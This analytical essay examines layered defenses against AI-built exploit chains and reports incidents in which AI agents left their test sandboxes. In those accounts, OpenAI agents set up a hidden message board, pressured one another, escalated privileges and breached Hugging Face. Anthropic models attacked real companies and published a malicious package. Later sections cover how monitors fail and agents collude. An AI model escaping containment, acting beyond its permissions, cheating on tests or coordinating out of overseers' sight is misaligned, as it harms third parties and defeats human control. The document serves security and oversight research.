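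The lists also give some indication of how the cost grows with each link. In 2019 Zerodium offered up to $200,000 for an exploit that only raised an attacker's privileges on a phone, a tenth of its price for the complete attack. If each link multiplied the cost by ten, as each layer does for the blind attacker in the five-layer example, a chain of four would cost 1,000 times as much as one link. A ratio of ten is more consistent with the costs of the links adding up, with the hardest links costing more than the others.

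Advertised prices are weak evidence of what an exploit costs to build, because they are maximum offers rather than actual sales, and buyers also pay for secrecy and reliability. Supply and demand can also change prices when the defenses stay the same. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, but phones had not become a hundred times harder to attack. In 2020, even though Apple had not removed any layers of defense, Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because researchers had submitted too many.

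### The chains of April 2026

Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had built nearly a dozen working chains of two to four flaws against the Linux kernel, each of which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. One chain used a first flaw to defeat address randomization, a second to read a piece of the kernel's data and a third to change memory. The model also exploited flaws in every major browser, and one of its exploits chained four flaws to escape two sandboxes. Researchers worked with the model to extend another browser exploit until a visit to a web page let the attacker write to the operating system's kernel.

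These exploits worked against fully hardened systems. But a larger test on Firefox left out the browser's sandbox, so it covered only one link of an exploit chain. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so routinely, succeeding 181 times and coming close another 29 times. These figures count successful runs, not different flaws.

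In FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers run, the model needed only one flaw. It was 17 years old and let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that used a common file-sharing service. Several mitigations that would normally hinder an exploit did not protect the affected code. The compiler added canaries only to functions that handled certain types of data, and this function handled a different type. FreeBSD also did not randomize the kernel's address. After several hours of scanning hundreds of files, the model produced a finished exploit with no human help beyond the first request.

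Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from reading the source code, because of the canaries. They learned otherwise only because the model attempted an exploit. A list of a system's mitigations can therefore overstate how many layers an attacker will meet, and the product rule applies only to the layers on the attacker's path.

### Remote attacks on Linux

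The same model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. A working remote exploit would have been worth more to an attacker than any of the model's local Linux exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the failure to the kernel's defense in depth. Part of the reason may be that someone with an account can make many kinds of request to the kernel and watch what happens, while a remote attacker can only send data and read the replies. The remote attacker may have faced much the same layers, but got less feedback and had fewer ways to prepare the attack.

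Several thousand failures do not establish that a remote exploit was beyond a serious attacker's budget. Suppose "several thousand" means 3,000 independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a remote exploit. All of them would still fail about one time in twenty. At $20 per attempt, the average for the OpenBSD search, an exploit would then cost about $20,000. This is only a rough guide, because scans for flaws are not the same as attempts at exploits, and repeated runs of one model are not independent.

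By October a later model had built an exploit chain. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model developed over several months. The table combines details from The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) and Baran's *Claude AI Builds One-Click Chrome and 0-Click Linux Exploit Chains* (2026).

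| Target | Flaws used | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Four | Code runs outside the browser's sandbox | The user opens a web page |
| Safari | At least two | The page reads data from other sites, such as email | The user opens a web page |
| Android phone | Three | The attacker copies data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone |
| Windows server | One | The server crashes, and stays down if the attack repeats | The server answers requests in HTTP/3, a recent web protocol |
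| Linux server | One, used twice | The attacker gains complete control over the network | The server accepts multipath TCP connections |

Anthropic describes all five attacks as chains, although two of them use only one flaw each. The Linux attack requires no login or user action, and Mythos Preview had failed to produce an attack of this kind. It only affects servers that accept Multipath TCP connections, which can use several network routes at once. Even so, the Linux kernel's record of resisting remote attacks by Anthropic's models ended only about six months after the company announced it.

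The new model may have been better at building exploits, or it may have found a flaw that was easier to use, and the published results do not separate the two. Human help may also have contributed. The Hacker News points out that Anthropic describes "little human involvement" without breaking down what people did at each step. Any such help would add to the cost, and a week of an expert's time could easily cost more than the computing.

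Other models have reached a similar level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits for them. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, is even better at finding flaws.

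### Spare links

The four Chrome flaws were a small part of what the research model found. Anthropic reported 62 flaws to Google, all of high or critical severity, and 13 of them were sandbox escapes. Google had fixed all 62 by Chrome version 156.

A stock of usable flaws at each layer would be valuable to an attacker because, if a defender repairs one, the attacker can substitute another that gets past the same layer. Someone who has found ten usable flaws at each of four layers has done 40 successful searches but could in principle assemble 10,000 chains. Many of these would not work, since a flaw may give the wrong kind of access for the next step. Even so, each layer's flaws multiply the number of possible chains while only adding to the search effort, which is the opposite of what a defender wants from layers.

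The Android attack used three flaws to get past three checks. One check was a six-digit code, which has a million possible values, but the model did not have to guess it because one of the flaws let it skip the check. A longer code would not have made this attack any harder, though it would have greatly increased the work of guessing.

In Safari, the model's attack read other sites' data directly without needing to run its own code, so mitigations that only prevent unauthorized code from running could not stop it. In CyberBinGym, the two attacks that still worked with mitigations on similarly succeeded because they changed unprotected data.

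### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues predict that mitigations based mainly on friction may become "considerably weaker" against attackers who use AI models, but that hard barriers will remain important. Their two examples of hard barriers are address randomization and W^X, a rule that no part of memory can be both writable and executable.

Good evidence supports the first half of the prediction. Penetration testers, who attack systems to test their security, told Anthropic that exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Much of the software's protection against these engineers was presumably the skill and patience an exploit requires, and the model supplied both.

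Mythos Preview got past address randomization in its Linux chains by finding one more flaw. In one case it did not need a memory-handling error, because the kernel deliberately revealed an address to ordinary programs. A defense that one more flaw can bypass adds only the work of finding that flaw.

In October, an extra protection sometimes added less work for the attacker. According to Baran, the model used the second flaw in the Chrome chain both to escape the engine's own sandbox and to defeat randomization in the first process, so it needed no separate flaw for randomization there. It did need one to learn the layout of the browser's more privileged process. Against Linux, it used the same flaw to learn an address and then to take control. A single error thus defeated two protections that look independent on a diagram.

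Address randomization slowed the Linux attack but did not stop it, although it is supposed to be a hard barrier. A failed try against this flaw did not crash the server, so the attacker could keep trying. In the test, learning the address took 48 minutes, about 90% of the attack's running time, and taking control took five more.

That delay helps more when the defenders respond quickly. By Lohn's formula, if a security team took an hour on average to notice and remove the intruder, a 53-minute attack would finish first about 41% of the time. Without the delay, the attack would take five minutes and finish first 92% of the time. If the team took a day on average, the figures would be 96% with the delay and nearly 100% without it, so the barrier would make little difference.

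The W^X rule is an even less clear case. It stops an attacker from writing new code into memory and running it, but not from reusing code already there, as the FreeBSD exploit did. Reusing code takes extra work but not a separate flaw. The attacker also has to know where the existing code is, so the rule is much more useful alongside address randomization. Evaluating the two separately would understate their combined effect, but multiplying their effects would be wrong if one flaw could defeat both.

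The distinction between friction and hard barriers is useful, but the same mitigation can be either, depending on the flaw and the attacker. One attacker may need a new flaw to get past it, another may need only an hour, and a third may not be slowed at all. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes with mitigations on and GPT-5.4 kept 6%, which suggests that the model matters too.

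### What a search costs

The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Anyone looking for the flaw would have had to budget for the whole search, without knowing whether $20,000 would be enough.

The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, which can be very disruptive but gives no access to its data. The search that found it produced several dozen findings, at an average cost of a few hundred dollars each. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. One of them was 16 years old, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

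Exploiting a flaw can cost much more than finding it. In the earlier Firefox work, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 and got two exploits, or about $2,000 each. It estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. Mythos Preview's 181 successes suggest that the cost of exploitation has since fallen sharply. Even if a similar set of attempts had cost ten times as much with the newer model, each success would have cost about $220, though many of the successes may have used the same flaws.

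Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws and asked it to choose the ones it could probably exploit. It chose 40 and succeeded with more than half. One of the more difficult exploits, which had to combine several steps, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. That figure is hardly comparable to the $200,000 that Zerodium once offered for control of a phone's kernel, because the Linux flaws were already public and the attack needed a permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users.

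Suppose that searching each of four layers turns up a usable flaw once in a thousand $20 runs. An attacker who can keep each flaw and look for the next needs about 4,000 runs, or $80,000. If all four flaws had to turn up in the same run, the attacker would need a trillion runs, costing $20 trillion. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and some flaws will be much harder to find than others. But people who build exploit chains can keep each flaw they find, so their costs should be much closer to the first figure.

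An attack costs more than the exploit it uses. Anthropic's figures include computing but not the salaries of the people who built the tools, chose the targets and checked the findings. Anthropic also says that finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take time and resources. GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 compromise of Zero Energy covers more of these steps, but nobody was trying to stop it. Published costs also come mostly from searches that succeeded, so an attacker should expect to pay more than the published amounts.

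### Whether defenders can search first

If a search is this cheap, a software maker can run it before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues compare AI agents to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, but defenders now run them continuously on important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect models to also favor defenders once software makers use them to fix flaws before releasing code.

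Chains make this argument stronger, because a defender only has to repair one link. Suppose software makers have repaired half of the usable flaws at each layer, and an attacker has built a four-flaw chain without knowing which flaws had been repaired. The chain has a one in sixteen chance of still working. Attacks that need only a single flaw, like the ones on FreeBSD and the Linux server, would still work half the time. But an attacker whose chain breaks may have to replace just one link, so repairs have to keep pace with the search.

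Defenders' best results are impressive. Firefox 150, released on April 21, included 271 repairs of flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The work took more than 100 developers about two months, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). Anthropic says maintainers have repaired the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws it highlighted in April, along with those in one of the Linux chains. It also waited for repairs before publishing the five attacks in October.

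Most other repairs have been much slower. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By November 2, Anthropic's project to find flaws in important software had produced 37,966 findings. Garrity counted 5,276 distinct flaws in the project's public register after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these and had yet to fix another 4,866, and Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193 to them. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the register but marked only 15 more as fixed.

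The 217 repairs in the register cannot be all that followed from the project, because Firefox 150 alone contained more. But if the register were typical, software makers would have repaired about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, and a chain of four of those flaws would still work 84% of the time. A chain breaks if any one of its flaws is repaired, but this doesn't help defenders much until a fairly large share of flaws has been repaired.

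The bottleneck is the people who review and fix flaws. In October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers then have to check the reports, write fixes and make sure these break nothing else. According to InfoQ (2026), Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said its security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. That is at least an elevenfold increase, and the number of maintainers has presumably not risen to match.

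The quality of the reports varies widely. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones, Poireault reports. By contrast, pancake, who maintains the software-analysis program radare2, received 372 reports with steps to reproduce each problem and noticed no false positives. He maintains more than a million lines of code, largely alone and as a hobby, and his policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours.

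Those 372 reports also suggest that a defender who searches first can still leave many flaws behind. Earlier in the year, Pancake had used OpenAI's tool and fixed everything it found, but Anthropic's later search still found hundreds of problems. A defender who runs one model until it finds nothing more may have removed only the flaws that model is good at finding, and an attacker may have a different or better model. The curl results are more encouraging, since they could mean that a well-tested program has fewer serious flaws left to find.

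AI could also take over some of the repair work, but it was not yet reliable when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested it in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under a range of conditions. Both models usually failed to produce a complete repair that left the program's normal behavior unchanged. Many repairs blocked some routes to a flaw and left others open, or passed the tests without removing the cause. An incomplete repair may be worse than none if it leads the maintainer to close the report. This is a small sample of difficult flaws, though, and newer models may do better.

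In Majumdar and Chavan's model, deterrence depends on the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair. Automated search has greatly increased the rate of discovery. If the extra reports delay repairs, some of that gain is lost, and adding a few more people to handle reports may help more than another thousand reports.

Even a good patch protects only the users who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 Windows kernel patches, it built eight complete exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control, without access to the source code. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the first demonstration for a Windows flaw took 31 minutes. Few organizations can test and install an update that quickly.

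Late updates also undo the advantage defenders get from attackers needing a chain. The one-in-sixteen estimate depends on each layer being patched independently, but a computer that has missed several months of updates is missing patches at every layer. An attacker can build a chain from the flaws that published patches reveal and look for machines that have none of those patches.

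## Incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic then searched its records and found four cases in which its models had attacked real organizations during hacking exercises. At both companies, safeguards that had looked separate depended on the same thing.

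### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), published with a technical report. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to message agents on other tasks. The sandboxes could reach one shared service, a package manager called Artifactory, so that agents could install software. OpenAI ran this service, but it had its own internet connection for fetching packages. A security tool monitored the research network, and staff were on call to respond to its alerts.

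On May 12, during a training run, one agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Over the next few weeks, such notes grew into a message board. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. A month later, they used a zero-day vulnerability to gain administrator rights over Artifactory.

OpenAI's staff or tools noticed warning signs four times, according to OpenAI's technical report. Three of these warnings came before the attack on Hugging Face but did not prevent it.

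| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The people who led the response in July did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
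| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic, and staff found signs of a break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

By July 8 agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt service and had set up a new message board. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next three days agents combined these with zero-days in Hugging Face's own software, ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

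Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

In Lohn's model, each detection ends the attacker's campaign and erases all progress. At OpenAI, the first two detections did not set the agents back at all, and the third set them back by less than three days. Better alarms alone might not have changed much, because the company had the June alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue.

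### One service beneath several layers

Artifactory caused two kinds of isolation to fail. Flaws in it let the agents reach the internet. Its ordinary file storage also let them reach one another, because they all used the same login.

The message board then weakened a third layer of defense, the agents' own judgment. Some agents recognized that the activity was unauthorized and refused to take part. OpenAI describes another agent that had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The attack needed only some willing agents, and they could use the board to persuade others.

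The board also let agents share their progress, so one that was stuck could start from what others had found. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the first board, but OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks that board existed. That experience probably made it easier for agents to think of building another. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights.

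OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several independent controls, which agents would have to get past "simultaneously". Independence would have helped, since flaws in one service could not have undone two kinds of isolation. But these agents could beat the layers one at a time and keep what they gained from each, so the total effort was only the sum of the effort each layer took.

Friction did little to stop agents this persistent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the secret value they needed, but they had read that the published test also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

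### Four incidents at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI announced its involvement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic had found by the end of July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

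All four cases happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. Each exercise gave the model a fictional target and a secret to retrieve from it. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | Real target | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | Broke in after it could not abort its task |
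| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data, in four runs that all continued after it recognized the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Users of PyPI, a public library of Python software | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then used one victim's credentials to get further into its systems |
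| Unreleased research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke into an application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time, and the January case went undiscovered for about seven months. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. The only layer known to have interrupted an attack was PyPI's automatic checks, which removed the malicious package after about an hour. By then, a security company's malware scanner had installed the package to inspect it and leaked the company's credentials, which provided a way into the company.

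These cases are weak evidence against layered defense because the agents had few layers to get past. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The company had not set boundaries in the instructions, checked that the sandbox was sealed, or run monitors that could intervene during a test.

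The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first appeared, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from various points in the record.

### The assumption that the environment was sealed

Both companies had switched off the filters that block hacking requests to measure what the models could do, which is reasonable if a model cannot reach anything real. Anthropic also told its models that they were in a simulation, which gave them a reason to treat any company they found as part of the exercise. Live monitoring seemed less urgent for the same reason, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. The filters, the models' restraint and the monitoring thus all depended on the assumption that the models could not reach real systems.

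Suppose, as a made-up example, that one test environment in 100 is open to the internet by mistake, that a model attacks a company it knows to be real one time in 100, and that filters miss one attack in 100. If these failures are independent, one test in a million leads to a real attack. Now the company running the test turns the filters off and tells the model that everything is simulated. If the model believes this and attacks whatever it finds, the chance is one in 100, which is 10,000 times as high. Another safeguard that relies on the environment being sealed would not reduce that chance.

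Correcting the assumption that the systems were simulated might not have been enough to stop every model. In July Anthropic thought its models had made an arguably reasonable mistake, but by September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the run, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Stronger hints that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

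The same belief would also have caused one of the monitors Anthropic later tested on these records to miss Mythos 5's behavior. That monitor, which looked for sabotage and recklessness after the fact, caught the other cases Anthropic tested, but here it relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch such behavior reliably. They check for unexpected internet access, among other things, so they don't depend on the model's assumption that nothing real is at stake.

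OpenAI has run similar checks on its own safeguards and says its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. The warning would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do in June. In a later test, OpenAI's standard customer software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

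### Approvals, exits and blind spots

Anthropic had already found weaknesses in the containment of its everyday products. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each risky action, and users approved roughly 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's account from May 2026. Users paid less attention the more requests they saw, so this layer grew weaker with use. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that the layer failed, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic then put the agent in a sandbox where it could do most of its work without asking, which cut requests by 84%. It also added an automatic reviewer, which catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

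A useful sandbox has to allow some outside connections. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its network filter allowed that traffic. An outside party reported that a malicious file could lead the agent to send a user's documents to an attacker's account on those same servers, because the filter checked only the destination. Anthropic has since changed the filter to also check whose account a request belongs to. Artifactory was the equivalent permitted connection at OpenAI, and in both cases blocking other connections did not limit what an agent could do through the permitted one.

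Isolating an agent can also prevent other layers of defense from monitoring it. Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. Many companies use security software to monitor their computers for suspicious activity, but this software could not detect what happened inside the virtual machine. Administrators could collect logs afterwards, but they couldn't watch the agent live.

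Adding a layer can make a system less secure if it makes attacks harder to detect. In the five-layer example with a 5% chance of detecting each failed attempt, about 16% of learning attackers get through undetected. If a sixth layer halved the chance of detection at every layer, about 30% would get through undetected. Cowork's virtual machine may not necessarily have such a large effect, but a company deciding whether to add a layer should consider how much it would reduce detection.

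Anthropic's standard isolation tools held up, but the network filter it had built itself failed. Anthropic says this is because well-resourced attackers have been testing the standard tools for years. OpenAI's experience fits this explanation less well, because Artifactory is a commercial product from another company. But Artifactory is designed to distribute software, and a long record of doing that well is weak evidence that it can stop an attacker.

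### Sandboxes and basic upkeep

Even long-tested tools may not hold against newer models. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded in August that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with hacking skills. GPT-5.6-Cyber had succeeded so often in the company's test that Trail of Bits no longer had any doubt. Each feature of a virtual machine, even a display, gives an agent more to attack. Anthropic's experience in May is compatible with this conclusion because it came mostly from ordinary use, where few agents would have been trying hard to escape.

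In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticizes OpenAI's staff as well as its sandboxes. He points out that after the crash in July, they rebuilt Artifactory but did not patch a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. On July 19, agents used a known kernel flaw to break out of their part of the system. In September, OpenAI paused some training again after it caught an agent reaching a chatbot outside its environment.

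Green also doubts that isolating each agent is enough if the agents still share a service. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He writes that replacing the package store with email and shared documents, and the test agents with people's personal agents, would produce "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". Nobody had seen such a worm in the wild when he wrote this. He seems right about the limits of sandboxes, which can restrict where messages go but usually cannot check whether an agent should obey them.

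McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, takes a more reassuring view, arguing that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic's four cases support this fairly well. In the first three, the models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four.

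The OpenAI case supports him less, because routine patching can't remove a flaw that nobody knows about. Upkeep could still have made the attack harder, since the agents also relied on exposed credentials, a shared login and an unpatched kernel, each of which saved them work. Basic upkeep therefore seems necessary, but a company that did all of it would still have needed someone to stop the run in June.

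### Attempts that nobody counted

There are only a few cases to learn from. Besides those at OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Security Institute reported one in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Green also mentions attacks on websites by Google's Gemini.

The companies responsible wrote most of the accounts of these incidents. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, observed in late July that Hugging Face, the victim, had published a 23-page report before OpenAI offered anything comparable. Since then, two outside organizations, METR (which evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research, have published their own report on the OpenAI case, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's.

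There may also be cases that no company has reported. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) believe that internal OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to a public library of Ruby software on May 11, a day before the first note on the Artifactory message board. They based their analysis on the packages, without access to the agents' records, and don't know whether an attempt to steal users' credentials succeeded.

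The known cases also don't show the miss rate for any layer. Anthropic's first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but nobody has said how many of the other runs had an open connection that the model could have used. OpenAI mentions failed attempts without counting them. On July 9, for example, its network controls blocked an agent that then found another way out, and Hugging Face's permissions blocked some requests for wider access. A layer that stopped 999 attempts in 1,000 could look as bad in these reports as one that stopped none, because the reports are mainly about the attempts that got through.

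## What follows for stacking checks on AI systems

AI developers stack safeguards because they don't expect any one of them to work every time. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, no single measure is likely to be enough, so the company layers several, as aerospace and nuclear engineers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists four kinds of layer: training models to behave well, keeping them in sandboxes, blocking harmful activity and monitoring.

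Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, likewise write that every current technique has flaws but that layering them can offer much stronger protection. They put safety training first, then filters around the finished product, then monitoring after release, and finally society's ability to withstand harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers that last layer in more detail. One example is an offline backup, which lets a company rebuild its computers after an attack. The report found little evidence on how well such measures work against harm from AI, but a backup should at least fail for different reasons than an AI monitor does.

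A list of safeguards can make a system seem to have more layers of defense than it does. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers five practices that developers rely on: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, controlling access and testing before release. The first four can each hinder an attacker, but testing only helps the developer decide what to release and how to protect it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much a layer is worth.

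### Seven techniques and their shared failures

In October 2025, Dung and Mai tried to work out which techniques for making AI safe would fail under the same conditions. They ran no experiments. Instead they used published research to judge how seven techniques would fare under seven conditions:

- Cost: developers are unwilling to give up performance or money for safety.
- Sudden progress: AI abilities become extreme or improve in jumps.
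- Early deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Spreading bad habits: training on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Hard judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Unsafe generalization: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

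The table omits conditions that Dung and Mai consider unclear for a technique, and two on which their own table and text disagree.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions it should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Cost, collusion |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers against written principles | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Cost |
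| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Early deception |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | Cost, sudden progress, collusion, spreading bad habits, hard judging |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Early deception, spreading bad habits, hard judging, unsafe generalization |
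| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | Sudden progress, spreading bad habits, hard judging |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to today's models, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. A developer who already uses human feedback therefore gains no protection against further conditions by adding the other two. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone is very risky.

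They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because unsafe generalization is the only condition that threatens both. That is still a serious gap, since this condition alone can defeat the pair, and Scientist AI is the only one of the seven techniques that should withstand it. Developers may also find the two hard to combine. Debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its good behavior in the same process, but today's models acquire most of their abilities first.

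Dung and Mai also say researchers should often favor techniques that fail under different conditions from the existing ones, even if they fail more often. Suppose the existing safeguards miss 10% of dangerous cases. Adding a technique that misses 5% of dangerous cases, all of which the existing safeguards also miss, reduces joint misses to 5%. Adding one that misses 30%, independently of the existing safeguards, reduces them to 3% by the product rule.

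Dung and Mai acknowledge that their analysis is exploratory, and it cannot be used to calculate a miss rate for any stack. They count a technique as vulnerable to a condition if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques that each fail half the time against a deceptive model might fail together half the time or only a quarter of the time, and the table would be the same. The table also does not show how likely each condition is.

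Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, but they consider it promising because it differs so much from the training techniques they compare. Whether monitoring adds an independent layer depends largely on what the monitors are built from.

### Checks built from similar models

The case against relying heavily on stacked monitors has three premises. Checks built from similar models and data miss the same things. When an attacker can retry and get feedback, the effort needed to beat each check adds up instead of multiplying. The monitored AI system may itself be searching for ways past the checks.

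AI monitors are often similar to the models they oversee. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. According to research summarized in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a model that judges other models tends to favor those that resemble it. A monitor may therefore be most lenient toward agents built on similar models.

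Yang measured how much this overlap matters for checks on agents' actions. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. In the comparisons with the most reliable records, pairs from different companies overlapped about as much as pairs from one company. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge. Yang estimated that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method, and the cause of the rest is uncertain.

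*SAGE* (2026), a proposed safety framework for generative AI, proves how much a common cause limits a stack. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a common cause defeats every layer. As the layers' other misses approach zero, the bound on joint misses approaches $\gamma$, and improving the separate layers cannot lower it further. In the earlier example of five layers that share a weakness to one attack in a hundred, extra layers would therefore barely reduce joint misses.

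A developer can combine checks that work in different ways. Yang also tested 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. On their own, the rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, almost exactly the rate expected if the two failed independently. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar mixture, with probes that read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, automated investigators and finally people.

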